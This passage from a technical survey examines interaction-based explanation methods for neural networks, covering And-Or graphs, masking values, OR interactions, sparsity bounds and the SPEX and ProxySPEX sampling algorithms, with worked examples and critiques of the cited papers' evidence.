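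The paper on absence states uses a different search, because counting the strong patterns takes too much computation for large inputs. Ren and colleagues show that wrong masking values break a high-order pattern into many lower-order ones, so they penalise low-order effects. They restore one variable to an input in which only $m$ others are unmasked, record how much the score changes, and adjust the masking values by gradient descent to make such changes small. These changes contain only low-order effects, because the restored variable can only switch on patterns of order $m+1$ or less. They set $m$ to at most 20% of the variables for images and 50% for tables.

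To test this, they generated 100 formulas whose correct masking values, all either 0 or 1, they could work out. The method got between 98.1% and 98.7% of the values right, whether the search began at 0, 0.5 or 1. A value counted as right if it was within 0.5 of the true one. On formulas from earlier research, the method got between 86.9% and 91.8% right, counting only the 61 of 92 variables that had a clear answer.

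These results show that the search finds its target values, but not that they are the right target, because Ren and colleagues define the true values in these formulas as those that switch the patterns off. The penalty also counts every low-order effect against the masking values as if it were an artefact, even if the network really does raise its score for, say, the single word "smart".

On census data, the learned masking values made occupation more influential than marital status. Ren and colleagues find this "somewhat consistent with our life experience" and consider competing explanations unreliable if they stress marital status. Life experience is a weak test of these explanations, because the network may have learned to rely on marital status.

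### Masked inputs unlike the training data

A network is trained on whole faces and whole sentences. A face with a grey square in place of its nose is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's score for it may have little to do with how the network handles real faces. All methods that remove parts of the input have this problem, including Shapley values computed by masking. The problem is worst for small patterns (see the previous section).

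*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) examines the problem for LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that give a number to each part of an input. It describes "missingness bias", a systematic distortion that can make a network misclassify inputs even when the relevant parts remain. One can measure this bias by masking parts at random and checking how far the network's predictions shift overall. The paper also cites 2022 research in which explanations of strongly biased networks failed standard tests, such as removing the parts the explanation ranks highest.

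And-Or graphs use the same kind of scores, so a bias in the scores also biases the effects. Suppose a network has three input variables, and the mask itself lowers its score by 1 no matter how many of them are masked. By the linearity axiom, the effects of this drop add to the real ones. The constant falls by 1, the effects of single variables and pairs don't change, and the effect of the pattern of all three variables rises by 1. In the three-input example, {a, b, c} would have an effect of 3 instead of 2.

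One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible content. Frye and colleagues (2021) and Covert and colleagues (2020), whose work Ren and colleagues discuss, average the network's output over the values that the missing variables are likely to have, given the ones that remain:

$$v(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

Here $f$ is the network's output and $x'_{N\setminus S}$ are the values filled in for the masked variables. If the filled-in values are realistic, the network never scores a face with a grey square. But the analyst needs a good model of the data, and Ren and colleagues describe a trade-off between that model's accuracy and the computation it requires.

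This approach can also assign effects to inputs that the network ignores, which is a drawback for a method that aims to describe the network. Suppose a table gives height both in centimetres ($a$) and in inches ($b$), and the network uses only $a$. Let the score be 1 for one person's height and 0 on average. If $a$ is missing and $b$ is present, the method infers $a$ from $b$, and the score is again 1. The effects are then 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and −1 for the pair. With fixed masking values, the only effect is 1 for $a$.

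Averaging over plausible values gives the network's average prediction when only part of the input is known, while fixed masking values show what the network computes when particular numbers replace the rest. Using fixed values fits better with the claim that the graph represents the network's own logic, but the results then depend on how the network behaves on strange inputs.

Ren and colleagues reply that an input that looks unnatural to people need not produce abnormal patterns in the network. Their criterion is whether masking removes the existing patterns without creating new ones. In one check, the average absolute effect was 5.53 for a normal input and 0.23 for white noise, so an unnatural input does not always trigger strong patterns. However, the objection is about sharp-edged grey patches, which white noise does not contain.

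They also compared masking methods on 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each method, they added up the absolute effects in partly masked images, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided the difference by the total for the original image. A lower number means masking left or created fewer effects.

| Masking method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
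|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Plausible values | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The last row is less informative than the others because the learning procedure was designed to shrink effects. Zero was by far the worst choice for the digits, even though the And-Or graph paper uses it as their starting value. Averages did better than plausible values on the digits but twice as badly on the photographs. These rankings are uncertain with only 20 images per dataset, but they don't support using one masking value for every network.

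Zhang and colleagues leave 15 of 25 blocks unmasked, which keeps the inputs closer to natural ones but means the graph cannot include those blocks. Another precaution is to compute the graph with several masking values and compare the results. A pattern that appears with averages, blur and plausible values is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

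## Representing alternatives with OR interactions

Sometimes either of two parts of an input is enough to produce the same effect. The 2023 And-Or graph has no node for this, because its root, called the noisy OR node, only adds up effects. Ren and colleagues also call the structure an "And-Sum" representation, which is more accurate.

A logical OR gives 1 whether one or five of its inputs are on. A noisy OR, a standard tool in probability models, gives the chance that at least one of several independent causes works, so two causes with a 50% chance each give 75%. A sum, unlike either OR, can exceed 1. If two patterns each have an effect of 2, together they add 4 to the score, and a third with an effect of −2 cancels one of them.

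### Why AND patterns describe alternatives badly

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". If either adjective alone raises the score for "negative" from 0 to 1, and the two together also give 1, then the AND effects are 1 for each word and −1 for the pair, as in the earlier two-input case. The −1 only corrects for counting the same evidence twice, but a reader of the graph might conclude that the two words together make the review sound better.

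The problem grows quickly with more words. If any one of $n$ words is enough, the score is 0 only when all of them are masked. With $X_i=1$ for a word that is present and $X_i=0$ for a masked one,

$$v=1-(1-X_1)(1-X_2)\cdots(1-X_n)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term for every nonempty set of words, with coefficient 1 for sets of odd size and −1 for sets of even size. AND patterns therefore need $2^n-1$ nonzero effects, and Theorem 1 rules out any shorter list of AND effects.

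Ten interchangeable words produce 1,023 effects of equal size, so no small group of effects stands out. Keeping only the lower-order effects doesn't help either, because the ten single words alone would give the full sentence a score of 10 instead of 1, and adding the 45 pairs would bring it to −35.

### The formula for an OR interaction

Li and Zhang's remedy is the *OR interaction*, which is active as long as at least one of its members is present. Their short technical note summarises techniques from a study of a network that plays Go.

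The formula for the effect comes from exchanging masked and present, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* shows. Treat the fully masked sentence as the input and the real words as the masking values. The AND patterns of this reversed problem are the patterns of absence described earlier, which are on when all their members are masked. Call their weights $d_S$. When the words in $T$ are present, the absence patterns that are on are those with no member in $T$:

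$$v(x_T)=\sum_{S\cap T=\emptyset}d_S$$

When every word is masked, all absence patterns are on, so all the weights together add up to $v(\emptyset)$. The sum above is therefore $v(\emptyset)$ minus the weights of the patterns that are off:

$$v(x_T)=v(\emptyset)-\sum_{S\cap T\neq\emptyset}d_S$$

The remaining sum covers exactly the sets with at least one member present, which is the condition for an OR interaction to be on. The effect of the OR interaction $S$ is thus $-d_S$, or written out,

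$$w^{\text{or}}_S=-\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(x_{N\setminus L})$$

for every nonempty $S$, with $v(\emptyset)$ as the constant. Here $x_{N\setminus L}$ is the input with only the variables in $L$ masked.

For the film review, let $a$ be "boring" and $b$ "disappointing". The formula gives

$$w^{\text{or}}_a=v(ab)-v(b)=1-1=0$$

$$w^{\text{or}}_b=v(ab)-v(a)=1-1=0$$

$$w^{\text{or}}_{ab}=-v(ab)+v(a)+v(b)-v(\emptyset)=-1+1+1-0=1$$

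A single OR interaction with an effect of 1 replaces the three AND patterns.

The OR effect of a pair is also computed from different inputs, which mask at most that pair. In a table with twelve columns, these inputs keep at least ten, so they look much more like ordinary data than the inputs used to compute an AND effect.

OR interactions have the opposite weakness. An idiom that needs all of its $n$ words takes one AND pattern but $2^n-1$ OR interactions. The earlier example with three inputs takes three AND patterns and seven OR interactions. Describing a network that responds to both idioms and synonyms would take a long list in either notation.

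### Fitting both kinds together

The AND-OR model therefore uses both:

$$h(x_T)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subseteq T}w^{\text{and}}_S+\sum_{S\cap T\neq\emptyset}w^{\text{or}}_S$$

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) also uses the split described earlier, which divides each score equally between an AND part and an OR part, then shifts a free amount $\gamma_T$ from the OR part to the AND part. The Harsanyi formula turns the AND parts into AND effects, and the formula above turns the OR parts into OR effects. The search looks for the values of $\gamma_T$ that minimize the sum of the absolute values of all effects.

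Here is the film review under four different splits. All four reproduce its scores exactly.

| "boring" | "disappointing" | Both (AND) | Either (OR) | Total absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The second row is the even split, where every $\gamma_T$ is zero and where Li and Zhang usually start the search. The third row has the smallest total, so the search should end there.

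In practice, the fit doesn't have to be exact. Zhang and colleagues solve

$$\min\sum_{S\subseteq N}\left|w^{\text{and}}_S\right|+\left|w^{\text{or}}_S\right|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left|h(x_T)-v(x_T)\right|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }T\subseteq N$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies to every masked input separately, so a large error on one input is not allowed even if the average error is small. The tolerance is meant to keep small fluctuations in the scores from adding many weak effects.

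Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, describe the procedure for language models:

1. Choose ten words from a prompt and record the log odds of one next token on all 1,024 masked prompts.
2. Split each score into its two parts, compute all AND and OR effects, and add up their absolute sizes.
3. Adjust the numbers $\gamma_T$, together with a small correction to each score, so that the total falls. Repeat until it barely changes.
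4. Keep the interactions whose effects exceed a threshold.

The adjustment usually takes 30 to 60 seconds per prompt on an ordinary processor, after the language model has produced the scores.

The papers set different tolerances. Li and Zhang suggest 5% of the difference between the scores on the original and the fully masked input, and Lou and colleagues use 1%. Zhang and colleagues use 2% of the average difference over many inputs. If a prompt has a score of 4 and its fully masked copy has a score of −1, the 5% rule allows an error of 0.25 on each masked input and the 1% rule allows 0.05. An interaction with an effect of 0.2 could disappear completely under the 5% rule but not under the 1% rule, so two studies can report different numbers of interactions for the same network.

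### Many exact descriptions of the same scores

Different combinations of AND and OR effects can match the same scores. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. An AND pattern and an OR interaction with the same single member are active in the same cases, so an analyst can add their effects together.

The remaining freedom matters more because AND patterns and OR interactions can replace each other. The preference for a small total selects one description for the film review above, but it doesn't always. Suppose instead that each adjective independently raises the score by 1, so that both together give 2. One description has an effect of 1 for each word and no interaction between them. Another, with the same total, has an OR interaction and an AND pattern over the pair, each with an effect of 1. With one word present, only the OR interaction is on, and the score is 1. With both present, the score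 is 1 + 1 = 2.

Both descriptions are exact, and each has two nonzero effects and a total of 2. But one treats the words as independent, while the other includes two interactions between them. A search that starts from the even split would probably return something close to the first description, because the even split already has the smallest possible total here. The starting point would determine that result, since the criterion can't distinguish between the two descriptions.

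Such ties are common because all interactions are on for the original input, so their effects must add up to the difference between its score and the fully masked score. If that difference is positive, the sum of their absolute values is at least that large, and any exact description without negative effects reaches this minimum. Minimising the sum therefore discourages effects that cancel each other, but exact descriptions without cancellation all have the same sum.

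A network could produce these scores with two units that each respond to one adjective, or with one unit that responds to either adjective and another that responds only to both. Since the scores are identical, fitting them can't distinguish between these networks.

Ren and colleagues rejected this kind of fitting in 2023. They wrote that automatically optimised effects "usually lack sufficient support for their physical meanings", so they computed Harsanyi dividends and only removed weak patterns afterwards. The AND-OR model still uses the dividend formula, but applies it to parts of the score that an optimiser chooses. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that learning the effects is equivalent to learning the split. Any set of AND and OR effects corresponds to some split, so the formula doesn't rule out any of them, and the 2023 objection applies to the newer method too.

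The ties may also affect experiments. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compares the interactions for the same question under prompt templates that differ only in formatting, such as "Answers" and "ANSWERS". In its examples, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable, meaning that their effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. The paper attributes this to hidden instability in the language models. Some of the instability may instead come from the fit, because a small change in the scores can lead the search to a different description with nearly the same total. Repeating the fit on unchanged scores from several starting splits would show how much comes from the fit.

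### A fact about the network or a shorter description

Li and Zhang believe the output is a mixture of AND and OR interactions, but they don't test this experimentally in their note. Zhang and colleagues go further in one passage and suggest regarding the interactions as primitive inference patterns that the network encodes, because a small number of them matches the scores on all masked inputs. But two descriptions of equal length can match those scores equally well, so a match doesn't show that the network uses the interactions in a particular description.

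Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they state that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned. They explain that their method projects the network's patterns onto the space of such interactions, and that the result is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. On this account, an OR interaction is a shorter description, and the ties above support that reading.

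An OR interaction can be a shorter description and still express a fact about the scores. In the first version of the film review, masking either adjective alone leaves the score at 1, and masking both lowers it to 0, whichever notation is used. The OR interaction records this pattern in a single number. An explanation method that masks one word at a time would miss the pattern and treat both adjectives as unimportant.

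Interactions in real prompts are harder to interpret because several share the same words. Lou and colleagues report an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" with an effect of −0.53 on the score for the next word "rules". They interpret OR interactions as redundant or substitutable evidence. If these two words were only substitutes, masking one of them would change nothing and masking both would raise the log odds by 0.53. But masking "fly" also switches off every AND pattern that contains it, so the score may change even though the OR interaction stays on. The two words are therefore substitutable within this OR interaction but may still differ in their overall influence on the prediction.

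## Why a few patterns can be enough, and how to find them

Theorem 1 guarantees an exact match only for a graph that keeps all $2^n$ patterns, which is usually far too many to read. It gives no reason to expect that a small fraction of them would nearly reproduce the scores. For the eight die rolls in the earlier example, every effect was at least 1 in absolute size, so a list that omits any of them gets some rolls wrong.

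Ren and colleagues therefore state the claim about small graphs as a remark, not a theorem. They claim that one can find far fewer than $2^n$ patterns whose effects approximately add up to the network's score on every masked input. Their evidence comes from experiments on various trained networks, in which a few patterns had large effects and most had effects close to zero.

### Discarding weak patterns

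Ren and colleagues start from the complete list of patterns and remove one at a time. At each step, they choose the pattern whose removal gives the graph the smallest total squared error over the masked inputs. The remaining patterns keep their original effects.

This rule does not simply remove the smallest effects first. A pattern of order $m$ is on in $2^{n-m}$ masked inputs, so removing it from the complete graph causes an error of $w_S$ on each of them. The total mismatch becomes

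$$w_S^2\cdot 2^{\,n-m}$$

In the example with three inputs, the effects were 1 for $a$, 2 for {b, c} and 2 for {a, b, c}. Removing {b, c} gives a mismatch of 4 × 2 = 8, because this pattern is on in two masked inputs. Removing {a, b, c}, which is on only in the original input, gives 4. Removing $a$ also gives 4, since its effect is half as large but it is on in four masked inputs.

With ten variables, the order of a pattern matters much more. Removing a ten-variable pattern with an effect of 1 adds 1 to the total squared error, while removing a one-variable pattern with an effect of 0.1 adds 0.01 × 512 = 5.12. The rule would therefore discard the stronger pattern first, and the graph would be wrong by 1 on the original input, the one the analyst wants to explain. So if a pruned graph contains only short patterns, the pruning rule may be part of the reason.

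To measure how much a pruned graph explains, Ren and colleagues use the ratio

$$R=\frac{W}{W+|\Delta|}$$

Here $W$ is the total absolute size of the effects in the graph, and $\Delta$ is the original input's score minus the signed sum of those effects. In the example, keeping {b, c} and {a, b, c} gives $\Delta=5-4=1$ and a ratio of 4/5, or 80%. Keeping $a$ and {b, c} gives $\Delta=2$ and a ratio of 3/5, or 60%. The total mismatch is 4 in both cases.

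The ratio measures accuracy only on the original input. Suppose the discarded patterns are $\{a, b\}$ with an effect of 3 and $\{a, c\}$ with an effect of −3. They cancel on the original input, so the ratio is 100%, but the graph is wrong by 3 when only $a$ and $b$ are present. A high ratio is therefore weaker evidence than a close match on the masked inputs.

In 2023, Ren and colleagues reported that 10 to 100 patterns were enough for most of their networks. They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses inputs slightly altered to mislead the network. On the TV news data, three networks needed fewer patterns to reach the same ratio after adversarial training, and their graphs had fewer nodes and edges. The extraction procedure was the same for both kinds of training, so the number of patterns depends at least partly on the network.

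### Counts and fit in 2026

Zhang and colleagues counted patterns in a wider range of networks, this time fitting AND and OR interactions together:

| Networks | Inputs | Variables | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and three ResNets, for images | 1,000 photographs, one for each ImageNet category | 10 blocks | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, for text | 100 sentences on subjects from monetary policy to public health | 10 words or phrases | 2,048 |
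| PointNet, for 3D scans | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts | 1,024 |

An interaction counts as salient here if its absolute effect exceeds the 2% tolerance of the fit. Inputs had an average of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions, depending on the model.

With ten variables, 79.1 is less than 4% of the 2,048 possible effects. This percentage is too favorable to the method, because AND patterns alone can reproduce all the scores of any network, so half of the candidates, the OR interactions, could always be zero. A fairer comparison is with the 1,024 masked inputs, since 1,024 effects are enough to describe any set of scores on those inputs. By that measure, the lists are between 1% and 8% of the length that a network without any structure would need.

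Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, added a constant to correct the average, and compared the resulting graph's scores with the network's on every masked input. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, was 0.997, varying by 0.002 between models. $R^2$ is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that always predicts the average score. At 0.997, the graph's typical error is about 5.5% of the typical distance between a score and the average.

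The fit is close, but it was measured on the same 1,024 scores the procedure used to compute the interactions, so it does not test the graph on new data. Also, most masked inputs are about half masked. With ten variables, 672 of the 1,024 inputs keep four, five or six variables and only one keeps all ten, so $R^2$ can be very high even if the graph is noticeably wrong on the original input. The PointNet result is less striking because 100 interactions is about a fifth of the 512 masked inputs.

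Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their fit is designed to encourage sparsity, and ask whether the interactions are truly sparse in practice. Running the procedure on an untrained network and on random scores would be a good test, but their main text and methods include neither control.

A calculation can rule out random scores. If the 1,024 scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best 100 Fourier terms would explain only about 43% of their variance. There are more AND and OR interactions to choose from, but 100 of them would still fall far short of 0.997.

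An untrained network is a more serious comparison than pure noise, because its scores have some structure. A score that adds up ten contributions needs only ten patterns, whether or not training produced it. *Two-Phase Dynamics* found that most of the strength in untrained networks is in patterns of medium order. This suggests longer lists of patterns, but the number of patterns can't be worked out from how strength is distributed across orders. Without that number, it is unclear how much of the sparsity comes from training.

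The number of interactions was fairly stable across model sizes, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle of the network's learned logic". This stability may have a simpler explanation. For every language model, the study varied only ten selected words or phrases and kept the rest of the prompt fixed, so more complicated behavior in larger models had little chance to appear.

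Lou and colleagues, also using ten words, report 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, but their fit has a tolerance of 1%, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.

### Average scores that rise smoothly

To explain the short lists, Zhang and colleagues look at how the average score changes as more variables are kept. Let $\bar v^{(k)}$ be the average score over all masked inputs that keep exactly $k$ variables. In the example with three inputs, the averages are 0, 1/3, 4/3 and 5. They propose two conditions:

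- **Monotonicity:** the average score rises with each additional variable.
- **Smoothness:** the size of the rise changes little from one step to the next. Formally, $|\bar v^{(k+2)}-2\bar v^{(k+1)}+\bar v^{(k)}|\le C/n$ for some constant $C$, after rescaling the scores to a range from 0 to 1.

In the example, the average rises by 1/3, then 1, then 11/3. Dividing the scores by 5 puts them on the right scale. The largest difference between consecutive rises is then about 0.53, so $C$ must be at least 1.6.

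Both conditions are plausible for a good classifier, whose score for "cat" should rise as more of the cat becomes visible. Revealing a particular patch may still lower the score, but averaging over many masked inputs evens out most such exceptions. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the inputs they tested met both conditions.

The averages are related to the effects in a simple way. Among the masked inputs that keep $k$ variables, a pattern of order $m$ is on in a fraction $\binom{k}{m}/\binom{n}{m}$. If $A^{(m)}$ is the sum of the effects of all AND patterns of order $m$, and there are no OR interactions, then

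$$\bar v^{(k)}=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{m=1}^{k}\frac{\binom{k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}A^{(m)}$$

For $k=2$ in the example, this gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, as it should. Only $A^{(1)}$ can be nonzero if the averages lie on a straight line, and only $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ can be if they lie on a parabola. So when the averages follow a simple curve, the total effect of high orders is small.

But these are only totals. The total for an order can be zero because it has no patterns, or because it has many large effects that cancel. Zhang and colleagues measure cancellation with

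$$\eta=\frac{\sum_k\left(|A^{(k)}_{\text{and}}|+|A^{(k)}_{\text{or}}|\right)}{\sum_S\left(|w^{\text{and}}_S|+|w^{\text{or}}_S|\right)}$$

which is 1 if effects of the same order and kind never cancel and close to 0 if they almost completely do. Their upper bound on the number of salient interactions is

$$U=\frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and $M$ is the smallest sum of absolute order totals that matches the average scores to within $\varepsilon$. If the fitted interactions reach this minimum, the absolute sizes of all effects add up to $M/\eta$. Each salient interaction contributes more than $\varepsilon$ to this total, so at most $M/(\eta\varepsilon)$ interactions are salient.

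To estimate the bound roughly, suppose the score rises from 0 for the fully masked input to 1 for the original, and let $\varepsilon=0.02$. $M$ can't be much below 1, because all interactions are on for the original input and must add up to its score. With $M=1$, the bound is $50/\eta$. The average $\eta$ was 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, which gives bounds of 133 and 202. At $\eta=0.1$ the bound is 500, and over 96.6% of the language inputs and over 86.9% of the image inputs had an $\eta$ above 0.1.

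The proof covers only the step from $M$ and $\eta$ to the bound. To estimate $M$, Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial sequences of average scores that meet both conditions, for each combination of $n$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$ they considered. They report the 95th percentile of $M$ from these simulations, so some sequences can have a larger $M$. They have no theoretical result for $\eta$ and measure it on real networks.

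The two conditions alone do not guarantee a short list. If each of ten variables adds 0.1 to the score, the average score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. If 20 pairs of variables also have an effect of 1 each, and another 20 pairs have an effect of −1 each, the pair effects cancel in every average. The line stays straight, but there are now 50 patterns instead of ten. In this case $\eta$ is 1/41 and the bound rises to 2,050, which is more than the number of possible interactions.

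So the argument depends heavily on $\eta$, which one can compute only after extracting the effects. At that point, the effects' total absolute size divided by $\varepsilon$ already limits how many can be salient. The theory helps explain why a list is short, but it can't predict that it will be short from a network's average scores alone.

The conditions are not necessary either. If a network's score is 1 when all ten variables are present and 0 otherwise, a single AND pattern describes it perfectly. But the average score does not rise smoothly, since it stays at 0 until the last variable is added and then jumps to 1.

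### The earlier proof

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, gave an earlier proof, which the machine learning conference ICLR published in 2024. Its first author is Qihan Ren, while Jie Ren led the And-Or graph paper. The proof concerns AND patterns only and uses three conditions:

- Patterns above some maximum order have no effect.
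- The average score rises as more variables are kept.
- The average score doesn't fall too quickly when variables are masked. If $\bar u^{(m)}$ is the average score with $m$ variables kept, minus the fully masked score, then $\bar u^{(m')}\ge(m'/m)^p\,\bar u^{(m)}$ for every $m'$ up to $m$.

The number $p$ sets how quickly the score may fall. With $p=1$, keeping half as many variables must preserve at least half of the average score, and with $p=2$ at least a quarter. In three language models, $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5.

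Under these conditions, Qihan Ren and colleagues prove that the number of salient patterns of each order is at most proportional to $n^{p+\delta}/(\tau|\eta|)$. Here $\delta$ is a correction, $\tau$ is the threshold for a salient effect, and $\eta$ is again the share of the effects that doesn't cancel, now for a single order. They compared the bound with real counts for ten variables, which allow 1,024 patterns:

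| Network | Average number of salient patterns | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| Five-layer network for TV news | 54.4 | 229.1 |

The first three are language models, tested on 1,000 sentences. For these models, a pattern counted as salient if its effect was at least 5% of the strongest effect. The bounds are four to seven times the real counts, so they leave much of the sparsity unexplained. With ten variables and a maximum order of nine, the first condition excluded only one pattern in this experiment.

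Between 84.5% and 89.9% of the sentences met the second condition. The others had more salient patterns (in Aquila-7B, an average of 65.9 instead of 30.2) but still far fewer than 1,024, so something other than the rising average must keep the number low in those sentences.

The paper also describes functions that need many patterns. One gives a score of 1 if the number of variables present is odd and −1 if it is even. Another is the sine of the sum of the variables. In both, adding variables one by one can repeatedly raise and lower the score. Real tasks can have this property too, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

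The newer proof allows OR interactions, so one interaction can describe "any of these ten words". The 2024 paper had to treat this case as an exception because describing it with AND patterns takes a long list. The newer proof also drops the maximum order and uses the smoothness condition in place of the limit on how quickly the score may fall. It finds $M$ by numerical optimization instead of using a formula in powers of $n$. Both proofs still need a measured value for cancellation.

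### Running out of masked inputs

Even if a network needs only 50 patterns, finding them by full enumeration with 30 variables takes more than a billion runs, one for each masked input. At a hundredth of a second per run, that is about four months for one prompt. With 100 variables, there are more than 10^30 masked inputs.

Selecting ten words reduces the computation. Lou and colleagues also suggest treating whole phrases or sentences as variables, which has the same effect. With either method, the graph leaves out much of what a long input contains.

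If few patterns matter, though, it should be possible to find them from far fewer scores. Someone who knows that a list of 1,024 numbers depends on only 50 quantities can work out those quantities without seeing the whole list, but it is difficult to find out which 50 matter.

### Finding interactions with coded masks

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can handle about 1,000 input variables. It searches for Fourier terms instead of AND patterns. A Fourier term changes sign whenever one of its members switches between kept and masked. Errors in the scores stay small in Fourier terms but can grow in AND effects. Kang and colleagues write that an earlier algorithm, which searched for AND patterns directly, failed in practice because of these errors.

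The method works as follows.

1. **Link the variables to switches.** SPEX uses eight switches and links each one to a random selection of variables. Flipping a switch masks all of its variables that were present and restores those that were masked. The eight switches have $2^8=256$ settings, which give 256 masked inputs.
2. **Sort the terms into bins.** A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 numbers. Every Fourier term of the full score falls into one of these bins, and the number in a bin is the sum of its terms. With 100 variables there are vastly more terms than bins, but if only a few terms are large, many bins will contain just one large term.
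3. **Identify the large term in each bin.** SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of variables flipped throughout. This changes the sign of a term if the set includes an odd number of its members. Repeating this with several sets gives a series of sign changes that identifies the term.
4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX uses three different random ways of linking variables to switches. A term that is alone in its bin under one of them may share a bin under another. Once SPEX has identified the term, it subtracts it everywhere, which may leave another term alone. This continues until the results settle.

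To see how the sign changes identify a term, suppose we number seven variables from 1 to 7 in binary (001 to 111). We flip all variables whose first digit is 1, then all whose second digit is 1, then all whose third digit is 1. If a term has one member and changes sign on the first and third flips, its member is 101, or variable 5.

Three flips are not enough for larger terms, because the pair of variables 3 and 5 changes sign on the first and second flips, just as variable 6 does. SPEX therefore chooses its sets with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from communications engineering. It can identify terms with up to five variables, even if some signs are wrong.

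The total number of runs is about $3\times 2^8\times 5\times\log_2 n$. This is around 25,500 for 100 variables and 38,300 for 1,000, so ten times as many variables require only 50% more runs.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of questions about longer texts. They measured $R^2$ on 10,000 random masked inputs per text, so this tests prediction, unlike the 2026 fit. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% better than methods that give one number to each variable. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest interaction of order 3 was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

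Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. They asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, and the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest the model may have overfitted to the original problem, where these words matter in the same way.

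### Learning the scores with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of compute with a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by also assuming that when a set of inputs has a large interaction, smaller sets within it usually have large ones too. For example, if {a, b, c} has a large Fourier term, then {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} probably do too.

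They tested this on 20 inputs each from a film review task and an image captioning task. For each large term, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the remaining term was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

AND patterns have this property automatically. If "take it easy" is the only pattern and has an effect of 2, the score has eight Fourier terms of size 0.25, one for each subset of the three words. The finding therefore fits well with a network that responds to combinations of words, although other kinds of functions could produce it too.

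ProxySPEX first runs the network on randomly masked inputs. It uses between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ inputs for $n$ variables, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 variables. It then trains gradient boosted trees to predict the scores. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether word 7 is present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.

These trees are good at finding nested interactions because each step adds the most useful split. If "easy" affects the score by itself, a tree will soon split on whether it is present, and later splits can then capture how "take" and "it" matter when it is. After training, an exact formula converts the trees into Fourier terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on two of the tasks. An optional last step adjusts the terms' coefficients to fit the recorded scores better.

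Butler and colleagues applied this method to inputs of up to 512 words. On average, it reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one number per variable. It was about three times faster overall than SPEX for a small text model and five times faster for a larger image and text model. These speedups were smaller than the saving in runs because training the trees also takes time.

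The trees can miss an interaction if no smaller interactions lead to it. If the score depends only on whether an odd number of three words is present, knowing whether one or even two of them are present gives no information about the score, so a tree has no basis for splitting on any of them first. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do worse on functions of this kind, even those with few terms.

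### What sampling gives up

Full enumeration guarantees an exact match on every masked input, and the AND-OR fit limits the error on each one. Sampling methods have neither guarantee. Their reported match is an average over random masked inputs, so the error on any particular input could be large. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the score has no sparse structure, and leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

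Randomly masked inputs also rarely resemble the original. If each of 256 words has an even chance of being masked, about 95% of the masked inputs keep between 112 and 144 words. A good $R^2$ is therefore strong evidence of a good fit on half-masked texts, but very weak evidence of a good fit on the complete text or one with two words missing.

This matters for And-Or graphs, because the AND effect of a small pattern depends on the scores with nearly everything masked. Butler and colleagues give formulas for converting Fourier terms into AND effects and OR effects, so one could build an And-Or graph from their results. With the sign convention used earlier, the AND effect is

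$$w_T=2^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(S)$$

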